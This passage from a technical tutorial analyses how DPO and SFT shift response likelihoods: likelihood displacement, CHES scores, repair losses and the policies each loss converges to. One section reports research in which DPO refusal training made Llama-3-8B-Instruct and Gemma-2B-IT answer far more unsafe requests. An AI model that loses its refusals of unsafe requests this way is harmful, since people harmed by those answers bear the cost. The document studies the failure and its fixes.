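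The rejected response's likelihood can't keep rising forever, because a model that gave nearly all its probability to the chosen response would have little left for the rejected one. But normal training runs rarely get near that point with long responses.

Whether the rise in the rejected response's likelihood matters depends on how that response differs from the chosen one. If it is a slightly clumsier version of a good answer, raising the likelihood of both is ordinary generalisation. But if it is the chosen answer with one wrong digit, SFT is training the model to write something very close to the mistake.

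### Where the overlap comes from

Two responses to the same prompt often share words, and the words they share after they first differ cause much of the unwanted change in likelihood. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse a pair of responses that differ in a single token partway through. They assume that the model predicts the shared ending more confidently after the chosen token than after the rejected one.

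When the chosen and rejected responses differ by one token, a DPO step doesn't change the likelihood of the tokens before it, because their contributions cancel. In the chosen response, the differing token becomes more likely and every token after it becomes less likely. The longer the shared ending, the larger the total drop in likelihood across those later tokens.

The likelihood of the chosen response's ending falls because DPO raises the probability of the same words in one context and lowers it in another, very similar one. The gradient for a token shrinks as the model assigns it a higher probability. The ending has a lower probability in the rejected response, so the downward push is larger than the upward one and partly carries over to the chosen response.

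In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained on a sentiment task in which the rejected answer gives the wrong label. The log-likelihood of the chosen answer rose when the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when both answers ended with "sentiment", and fell further when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement".

However, the scores in the two cases where likelihood fell didn't satisfy the inequality meant to predict a fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. The inequality describes one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair, while real training takes larger steps on many pairs and usually uses AdamW. The inequality explains how a fall can happen but doesn't reliably predict one.

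Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a measure that does predict it well. They call the fall likelihood displacement. Their measure uses hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes at each position just before turning them into token probabilities. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

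$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on the scores but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients, so a developer can compute it with one forward pass over the data.

Researchers ran DPO separately on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of CHES score, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For every model, the chosen log-likelihood fell more in sets with higher scores, and it rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted these changes, so the overlap that matters isn't simply shared text.

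Response length also affects the CHES score. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of the two responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to $H_w\cdot H_l$. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one.

### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

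They showed both kinds in a very simple setting, where the model reads a statement and says in one token whether it agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
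| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The result in the first row is harmless because the model still answers yes. In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one answer over a similar one made the opposite answer more likely.

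An invented example shows how this can happen. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding vector. Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 1) for "No", (0, 2) for "Never" and (1, −1) for "Yes". DPO moves the hidden embedding along "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1), the same direction as "Yes".

A movement half that long adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "Never" and leaves that of "No" unchanged. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become 0.75, 0.02 and 0.24. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled. Subtracting "Never" removed the negative meaning that the two answers share.

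Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove that in a single-token task the chosen token's likelihood always increases. This is consistent with these experiments because the proof assumes that the hidden embedding is frozen and only the last layer is trained. In the example above, training changes the hidden embedding.

The push against the rejected response has another side effect in longer texts. Once the two responses diverge, the rejected one passes through contexts that the chosen one never reaches, so no upward push balances the downward one there. Suppose that in such a context the rejected token has probability 0.01, the most likely token 0.80, and a third token 0.19. One step of size 1 against the rejected token changes these to about 0.002, 0.88 and 0.11. The most likely token gains probability, and the third token loses some even though the data contain nothing against it. Ren and Sutherland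 named this the squeezing effect.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, repeating the same preference data for 500 epochs. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell, while the probability of two responses that never appeared in the data rose. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the rejected likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and dispersion of probability to unseen ones.

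Their explanation is less convincing than their observation. Like *Rethinking DPO*, they rely on a derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability. This derivative grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, but the softmax cancels that growth. In their own calculation for individual tokens, the two gradients have the same scale. Shared parameters, which they also mention, explain the decline better.

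### When the model stops refusing

Displacement has done damage in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. For prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as better than answers, using a reward model to break ties.

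DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so DPO was pushing down the likelihood of one refusal to promote another, much like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

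A chosen-only loss would probably handle the pairs of refusals better than DPO, because raising the likelihood of the chosen refusal would also raise the likelihood of a rejected refusal that overlaps with it. It would do worse on the pairs in which neither response refuses, since it would train the model directly on an answer to an unsafe request.

Razin and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses worked, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. The pairs they kept mostly contrasted a refusal with an answer, which suggests that a few clear contrasts can be more useful than many unclear ones.

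### DPO doesn't limit what other responses can gain

In an undated blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho argues without experiments that lowering DPO's loss gives no reason to expect a chosen response to be much more likely than an arbitrary sequence of text. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.02. If these shrink to 0.0002 and 0.00002, the loss is the same, but almost all the probability is now on text that annotators never compared.

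A high likelihood for the chosen response limits the likelihood of every other response, including the rejected one, because the probabilities sum to one. If the chosen response has probability 0.6, no other response can exceed 0.4. SFT raises the likelihood of the chosen response, but for long responses it never raises it enough for this limit to matter much.

Cho proposes averaging DPO's loss over pairs sampled from the current model, instead of pairs from a fixed dataset. The gradient of that average has an extra term involving the likelihoods of both responses. This term shifts the model towards responses on which the loss is already low, so that the preferences it learns apply to the text it writes. The method is difficult to use, as Cho acknowledges, because a person or program must judge new pairs throughout training.

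### Losses that protect the chosen response

Several methods keep the rejected response but change its influence relative to the chosen one. Suppose a loss gives $s_w$ a weight of $k$ and $s_l$ a weight of 1. In the example with scores (1, 2) and (1, 3), the chosen log-likelihood then changes by $5k-7$ and the rejected one by $7k-10$. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if $k$ is between 1.40 and 1.43. Below that range both fall, as under DPO, where $k=1$, and above it both rise, as under SFT.

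The range is this narrow because the two scores are nearly parallel. If their dot product were 2 instead of 7, any $k$ between 0.4 and 5 would work. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest dividing each score by its own length, which amounts to setting $k=\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$. This value is 1.41 here and always falls within the range. But when the scores are nearly parallel, a step with this $k$ still changes the two responses' likelihoods very little, so normalizing can't make up for a lack of contrast in the data.

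**DPO plus a chosen log-likelihood term.** The simplest repair is the combined loss already described, which adds the SFT loss with a coefficient α:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term dominates from the start, so in the example the rejected response also becomes more likely. A much smaller α would be enough to keep the likelihood of the chosen response from falling, since any α above 0.02 makes it rise at the start of training.

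**DPO-Positive (DPOP).** This loss subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(m-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

DPOP is the same as DPO while the chosen response's likelihood is at or above its reference value. When the likelihood falls below that value, $k$ becomes $1+\lambda$. The penalty therefore counteracts drops below the reference value but does not push the likelihood above it. In a toy task in *Rethinking DPO*, DPOP kept the probability of one chosen response almost exactly at its reference value.

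**Bounded-DPO (BDPO).** *Rethinking DPO* introduces a loss that limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

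$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here λ is the policy's share of the mixture. Setting λ = 1 gives DPO, while setting λ = 0 cancels out the rejected response and leaves the one-sided logistic loss. BDPO therefore lies between DPO and a chosen-only loss, and moves towards the chosen-only loss during training because the rejected response's gradient shrinks as that response becomes less likely.

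The mixture also guarantees a minimum for the chosen response. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model. If the loss never rises after that, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)$ can't fall below its starting value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. The mixture is always at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

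With λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, but the proof considers only a single pair in isolation. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the limit isn't guaranteed for those pairs.

*Rethinking DPO* compares the likelihoods under all four losses, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered both likelihoods, while the other three losses raised the chosen likelihood and lowered the rejected one. DPO with the added likelihood term (α = 1) pushed the likelihood of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference model, while DPOP and BDPO stayed close to it. Training for 100 epochs on so few pairs is an extreme test, and a normal run would show smaller changes.

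The benchmark results come from ordinary training runs. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + chosen log-likelihood | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO (λ = 0.5) | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

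BDPO has the best score in each column, but the differences are small. Each number comes from one training run, and a score on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of nearly 2 points. These results show that protecting the chosen likelihood didn't noticeably hurt the model, but they don't establish that it made the model better.

Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO sets β separately for the chosen and rejected responses. Lowering the rejected response's β from 0.1 to 0.08 slightly improved Baichuan2-33B on maths problems, from 29.9% to 30.1% on one test and from 80.2% to 81.2% on another. In poem generation, which is easy to score because the poems follow strict rules of form, results improved as this β fell to about 0.08, then got worse. Yan and colleagues conjecture that a very small value makes DPO behave like SFT on the chosen responses. If so, the worse results below 0.08 indicate that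 training on the rejected responses was helping on that task.

**Gradient-aligned token weights.** A rejected response is rarely wrong in every word. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, reduce the penalty on those rejected tokens that overlap most with good responses. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so each rejected token's log-ratio $\rho_t$ can have its own weight $w_t$:

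$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAW-PO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t\Big)$$

To set the weights, they take the dot product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, and with the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's alignment, $a_t$. Dividing by the largest absolute alignment in the response gives the weight:

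$$w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{a_t}{\max_{t'}|a_{t'}|}\Big)$$

This remedy shrinks the parts of $s_l$ that point along $s_w$, whereas the others change the balance between $s_w$ and $s_l$. The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the most clearly bad token gets at most 0.73 of DPO's penalty. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a weaker penalty overall, but random or uniform weights with the same average did worse.

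Dutulescu and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs and averaged scores on 11 benchmarks over three runs. GAW-PO scored 41.99, DPO 41.02 and the starting checkpoint 39.86. Two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for coding, account for nearly three-quarters of the gain over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored below the starting checkpoint.

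The larger difference appeared at lower values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model. DPO did best around β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at β = 0.002, where GAW-PO did best, with an average of 47.82. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, which is high for DPO and may have worsened its drop. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though the weights can be reused.

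### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

The likelihood of one exact response is a poor measure of how well a model answers. A good answer to an open question can be worded in many equally good ways, and a model can become less likely to write any particular version while its answers improve overall. Llama-3-8B's shift from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word is a simple example.

Sometimes a fall is even unavoidable. Suppose the chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference model's own samples. Their average log-ratio is then

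$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change from the reference model, good or bad, lowers the average log-likelihood of responses sampled from that model. Real chosen responses are the better ones among the samples, so their likelihood has some room to rise. That room shrinks as the reference model gets closer to the source of the chosen responses, for example after SFT on those same responses.

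Results from Yan and colleagues fit this. They trained Baichuan2-13B on maths problems with four combinations of chosen and rejected responses. They used samples from Baichuan2-33B in place of the smaller model's own because the two models had the same training data. The table below shows changes in average log-likelihood per token, and its last column shows the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

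| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 32.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen-7B | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen-7B | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% |

The chosen likelihood fell only in the run that worked best, and it rose in the two worst runs. In the best run, the log-likelihood changed by −0.05 per token, which adds up to −10 over a 200-token solution. That makes the exact solution about 22,000 times less likely, yet the model solved more problems. The table shows that the chosen likelihood is a poor guide to quality, but not that the fall helped, because the runs used different data.

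A fall in the likelihood of the chosen response is more worrying when that response is nearly the only acceptable one, or is a demonstration the model should reproduce. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues cite human-written solutions in maths and coding, and responses from a stronger model that a smaller one is supposed to imitate.

Training on the model's own samples doesn't make a fall in likelihood safe either, because the two chat models that stopped refusing were also trained on their own samples. Those cases differ from the maths runs in which responses gained probability, and a developer can only find that out by sampling from the trained model and reading or scoring its outputs.

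## Which policy does each loss aim at?

Training moves a policy towards the distribution that minimises the loss. Real runs stop long before reaching this distribution, but it shows where more data and longer training would lead. We can find it by assuming unlimited data for a prompt and a model that can represent any distribution over responses.

Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses. The average SFT loss is then

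$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi_w)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_w)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the SFT loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta=\pi_w$. SFT therefore converges to the chosen distribution, producing the chosen responses in the proportions in which they occur in the data.

### What DPO converges to

DPO uses $\sigma(m)$ as its prediction of which response won. Take all the pairs that contain two particular responses, $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a\succ b)$ be the share in which $a$ won. A logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so at the minimum

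$$\beta\rho_\theta(x,a)-\beta\rho_\theta(x,b)=\log\frac{P(a\succ b)}{P(b\succ a)}$$

If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the right-hand side is $r(x,a)-r(x,b)$, and the solution is $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The solution doesn't depend on how often $a$ and $b$ occur in the data, as long as the annotators compared them.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a second formula, its Theorem 4.3, which doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi_l$ be the distribution of the rejected responses. If the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

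$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This follows from the condition on the margin. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, "$a$ beats $b$" occurs with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The log of their ratio is $\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$, so $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ acts as the reward.

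The chosen and rejected responses are independent if, for a given prompt, knowing the rejected response gives no information about the chosen one. This holds when a developer takes the chosen responses from one model and the rejected ones from another, as the Olmo 3 team did. It fails when an annotator picks the better of two samples, because the choice depends on both.

### A sampler with two kinds of answer

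Suppose a model answers in style A 80% of the time and in style B 20% of the time. Annotators prefer B to A in 75% of comparisons and have no preference between two answers of the same style. The developer samples two answers per prompt from this model, collects a preference label for each pair, and uses that same model as the reference.

Both answers have style A in 64% of pairs and style B in 4%. The other 32% have one answer in each style, and annotators choose B in three-quarters of those. So B makes up 4% + 24% = 28% of the chosen answers, although annotators prefer it to A three to one.

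For DPO, the difference in reward is log 3, about 1.10. The reference odds of B are 0.25, and DPO multiplies them by $3^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, this gives odds of 0.75, or a 43% probability of B. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 59,049. The last column below shows how often each policy's answer would beat one from the original model.

| Policy at the minimum of the loss | Share of B | Win rate against the original model |
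|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 50% |
| One-sided logistic, β = 1 | 25% | 51% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 28% | 52% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 43% | 56% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | over 99% | 70% |

Training with the one-sided loss produces a policy between the original model and the chosen distribution, because the loss gives less weight to responses that have already gained probability. At β = 0.1, the loss is almost the same as SFT.

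Chosen-only data mix how good a response is with how often the model sampled it. If a model samples response $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$, and $y$ beats a random sample with probability $v(y)$, then

$$\pi_w(y)=2\,\mu(y)\,v(y),\qquad\pi_l(y)=2\,\mu(y)\,\big(1-v(y)\big)$$

Since $v(y)$ can't exceed one, picking the better of two samples can at most double how often a response appears. Even an excellent answer that the model gives 1% of the time makes up at most 2% of the chosen data. The rejected responses make it possible to separate how good a response is from how often the model gives it, because $\mu(y)$ cancels when $\pi_w$ is divided by $\pi_l$.

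The example also shows how much the independence assumption matters. Theorem 4.3 gives 42% B at β = 1, close to the correct 43%. But if B beat A every time, the theorem would give 77%, while the real DPO loss would keep pushing B towards 100%.

### Can DPO do better than its chosen responses?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* infers from Theorem 4.3 that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. It argues that when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the two factors of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and DPO's optimum is exactly $\pi_w$. DPO and SFT then aim at the same policy.

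The conclusion depends on β = 1, but the paper gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range. At β = 0.1, the same formula raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the tenth power. If B makes up 28% of the chosen responses and 20% of the reference model's responses, it makes up 95% of the optimal policy's. DPO extrapolates the difference between the reference and chosen distributions, so it can move beyond the chosen distribution that imitation reproduces. The quality DPO can reach is still limited, but the limit is closer to the best responses in the data than to the average chosen response.

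The paper's argument about rejected responses is stronger. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only where $\pi_w$ is small give similar ratios, so swapping one bad set for another may change little. But if the rejected responses have the same distribution as the chosen ones, the ratio is one everywhere and the optimum is the reference model.

Whether a policy should favor B this much more than the annotators did depends on why they disagree. If the 25% who chose A made mistakes, giving B nearly every time is right. If they have different tastes, DPO at β = 0.1 almost never gives them what they want. Raheja and Pochhi use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where all the probability is on the highest-reward response.

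Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the ideal policy as the one that reproduces the annotators' preference odds. They trained a model with three possible responses on comparisons that matched ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.00001, DPO put all the probability on the first response.

At a fixed β, DPO provably can't improve the model on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. For example, if the ideal probabilities of three responses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reference model already matches them, DPO's optimum at β = 1 is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. SFT has a milder form of the same problem because it aims at the distribution of chosen responses, which is 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 when two responses are sampled from this model and the winner is kept.

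### One pair per prompt

Most preference datasets contain one labelled pair per prompt, so the chosen response wins 100% of the observed comparisons. DPO's loss therefore approaches zero only as the chosen response becomes infinitely more likely than the rejected one. Even then, almost all the probability can go to text that nobody has judged, as in Cho's example.

With one pair per prompt, DPO's loss fixes only the ratio of the chosen response's likelihood to the rejected one's. Hu and colleagues show that the reference model has no effect on DPO's minima at any positive β. SFT has a single minimum, which puts all the probability on the chosen response. A model at that minimum would always give the same memorised answer, but it would at least be one that an annotator preferred.

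Early stopping, small learning rates and shared parameters keep both methods away from these minima in practice. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. So when a DPO model stays near its reference, it is largely because of how the developer trained it.

This also weakens DPO's connection to RLHF. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Hu and colleagues prove that when the policy is constrained, the RLHF and DPO objectives can have different optima. In their three-response model, adding the same weight penalty to both objectives made the learned policies diverge, and a stronger penalty increased the difference.

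### Chosen-only training as policy improvement

A well-established argument supports training only on good responses, even though the two-style example makes SFT look too conservative. The argument treats reward as a probability of success.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, set it out using expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Let $S$ be the event that a response succeeds, with probability $p(S\mid y,x)$. The goal is a policy with a high average chance of success. For any distribution $q$ over responses,

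$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(S\mid y,x)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The method alternates between two steps. The E-step chooses the $q$ that makes the two sides equal for the current policy, here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the current policy's successful responses:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(S\mid y,x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(S\mid y',x)}$$

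The M-step holds $q$ fixed and changes $\pi$ to raise the right-hand side. Only $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ depends on $\pi$, so the M-step is maximum likelihood on samples from $q$. With accept-or-reject labels, it is exactly SFT on the accepted samples. The right-hand side is a lower bound that equaled the left-hand side before the M-step, so raising it must also raise the success rate.

SFT on the chosen responses in the two-style example is one such step, with "success" meaning a win against a random sample from the original model. B wins 70% of the time and A 45%. Weighting the original shares of 20% B and 80% A by these win rates gives the same 28% B. The step is guaranteed to raise the average success rate, but here it does so only from 50% to 52%.

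A chosen-only loss can also have the same target as DPO. When a numerical score is available, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the success probability proportional to the exponential of the score divided by a temperature. If the score is the reward and the temperature is β, $q$ is the same as DPO's optimum. In the example with β = 0.1, the filter would accept every B answer and one in every 59,049 A answers. SFT on the accepted answers would then aim at the same policy as DPO. However, this filter requires the rewards, and a label from a single comparison is a much weaker filter.

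### Repeating the filter

The developer can repeat this small step by sampling new pairs from the updated model, collecting new labels and running SFT on the winners again. The share of B then rises from 20% to 28%, 38% and 50% over the first three rounds, and passes 99% in the eleventh.

If the filter stays the same, the number of rounds has the same effect as 1/β. Each round multiplies a response's probability by its chance of acceptance, so $k$ rounds multiply it by the $k$th power of that chance. If the chance of acceptance is proportional to $e^r$, ten rounds of SFT reach DPO's optimum at β = 0.1. In theory, DPO reaches this optimum from a single dataset, whereas repeated filtering needs new samples and labels each round. The new labels do have the advantage of covering responses that the current model gives.

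Several methods from before 2025 work this way. RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) samples several responses per prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on it. ReST (2023) filters batches of the model's own samples by reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ReST and the earlier STaR as SFT with weights equal to sampling frequency times reward.

### SFT as a lower bound on the success rate

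Recent work connects SFT on filtered data to reinforcement learning more directly. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and let $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The success rate of the new policy can be written as an average over the old policy's samples. Since $u\ge1+\log u$ for every positive $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(1+\log u)\,R\big]$$

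Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the correct samples, which SFT maximises. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this proof and credits the approach to Qin and Springenberg.

The two sides of the bound are equal when the policy matches the reference model, and the gap grows as the policy moves away from it. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time. SFT's optimum multiplies the probability of each correct response by five, so the true success rate is 100%, but the bound guarantees only 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or 52%.

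The gap is harmless here because the policy that maximises the bound is also one of the best possible policies. It matters when responses succeed only some of the time. If B succeeds 70% of the time and A 45%, maximising the bound gives a policy that produces B 28% of the time, while maximising the success rate gives one that always produces B.

One remedy is importance-weighted SFT, which *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses as a baseline. It multiplies the log-likelihood by $u$, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8, so examples that have gained probability count for more. It still needs no rejected responses. If the weights are computed over whole responses, left unclipped, and held constant when differentiating, the method gives the exact gradient of the success rate. The paper's version computes weights token by token, so it only approximates that gradient.

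If the samples come from the current model, SFT on the correct ones is more than a bound. The average score of the successful samples estimates the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, a result that *RL2ML* (2026) restates from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the success rate $q_\theta$ itself, and the two gradients are related by

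$$\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{q_\theta(x)}\nabla_\theta q_\theta(x)$$

The directions are the same for any one prompt. Across prompts, the factor $1/q_\theta$ gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets a factor of 100, and one that it solves half the time gets a factor of 2.

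REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm, adds up the scores of the successful samples and divides by the total number of samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changes only the divisor, using the number of successful samples instead. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, neither method pushes down the probability of a failed response, and failures affect the update only through their number. The equivalence with SFT holds only while the samples come from the current policy. Once the policy has moved, further SFT on the old samples pulls it towards the old policy's successes.

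### Is SFT a special case of implicit-reward learning?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT learns an implicit reward, as DPO does, but that in SFT the KL term drops out and no longer constrains the policy.

They start with a policy that should match an expert's distribution $\pi_E$ while staying near the reference model:

$$\min_\pi\;D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

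Here $D$ is any of a family of divergences. Each can be rewritten as a search over reward functions, using its convex conjugate $f^*$. For each reward, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the reward can be replaced by β times the log-ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Wang and colleagues then choose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and take its conjugate to be $f^*(t)=t$. This leaves the SFT objective, β times the average log-likelihood of the expert responses, plus terms that they treat as constants.

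The proof by Wang and colleagues has a gap. The conjugate of total variation equals $t$ only for $t$ between −½ and ½, and is infinite elsewhere, so the reward must stay within that range. They carry such a restriction through several lines and then drop it. A divergence whose conjugate is $t$ everywhere would be zero for a perfect match and infinite otherwise, so the policy would have to copy the expert exactly and the KL term couldn't change the answer.

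The difference can be large. Suppose the expert always gives B, the reference model gives B 20% of the time, and β = 1. Minimising total variation plus the KL term yields a policy that gives B 40% of the time, while SFT yields one that gives B 100% of the time. Without the restriction, the derivation therefore describes exact imitation, which already follows directly from the cross-entropy formula.

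SFT learns an implicit reward, but so does any other training method, because every policy that gives all responses some probability is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward, namely β times its own log-ratio. The important difference is which reward each method learns. In the two-style example with β = 1, annotators' choices imply that B's reward is 1.10 higher than A's. DPO's implicit rewards also differ by 1.10 at its optimum, while SFT's differ by only 0.44.

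Wang and colleagues propose using a smaller learning rate during SFT to make up for the missing KL term. They cut it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3 8B and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Usual SFT rate | Smaller SFT rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B after SFT | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after SFT and DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% |
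| Mistral 7B after SFT | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 15.6% | 21.5% |

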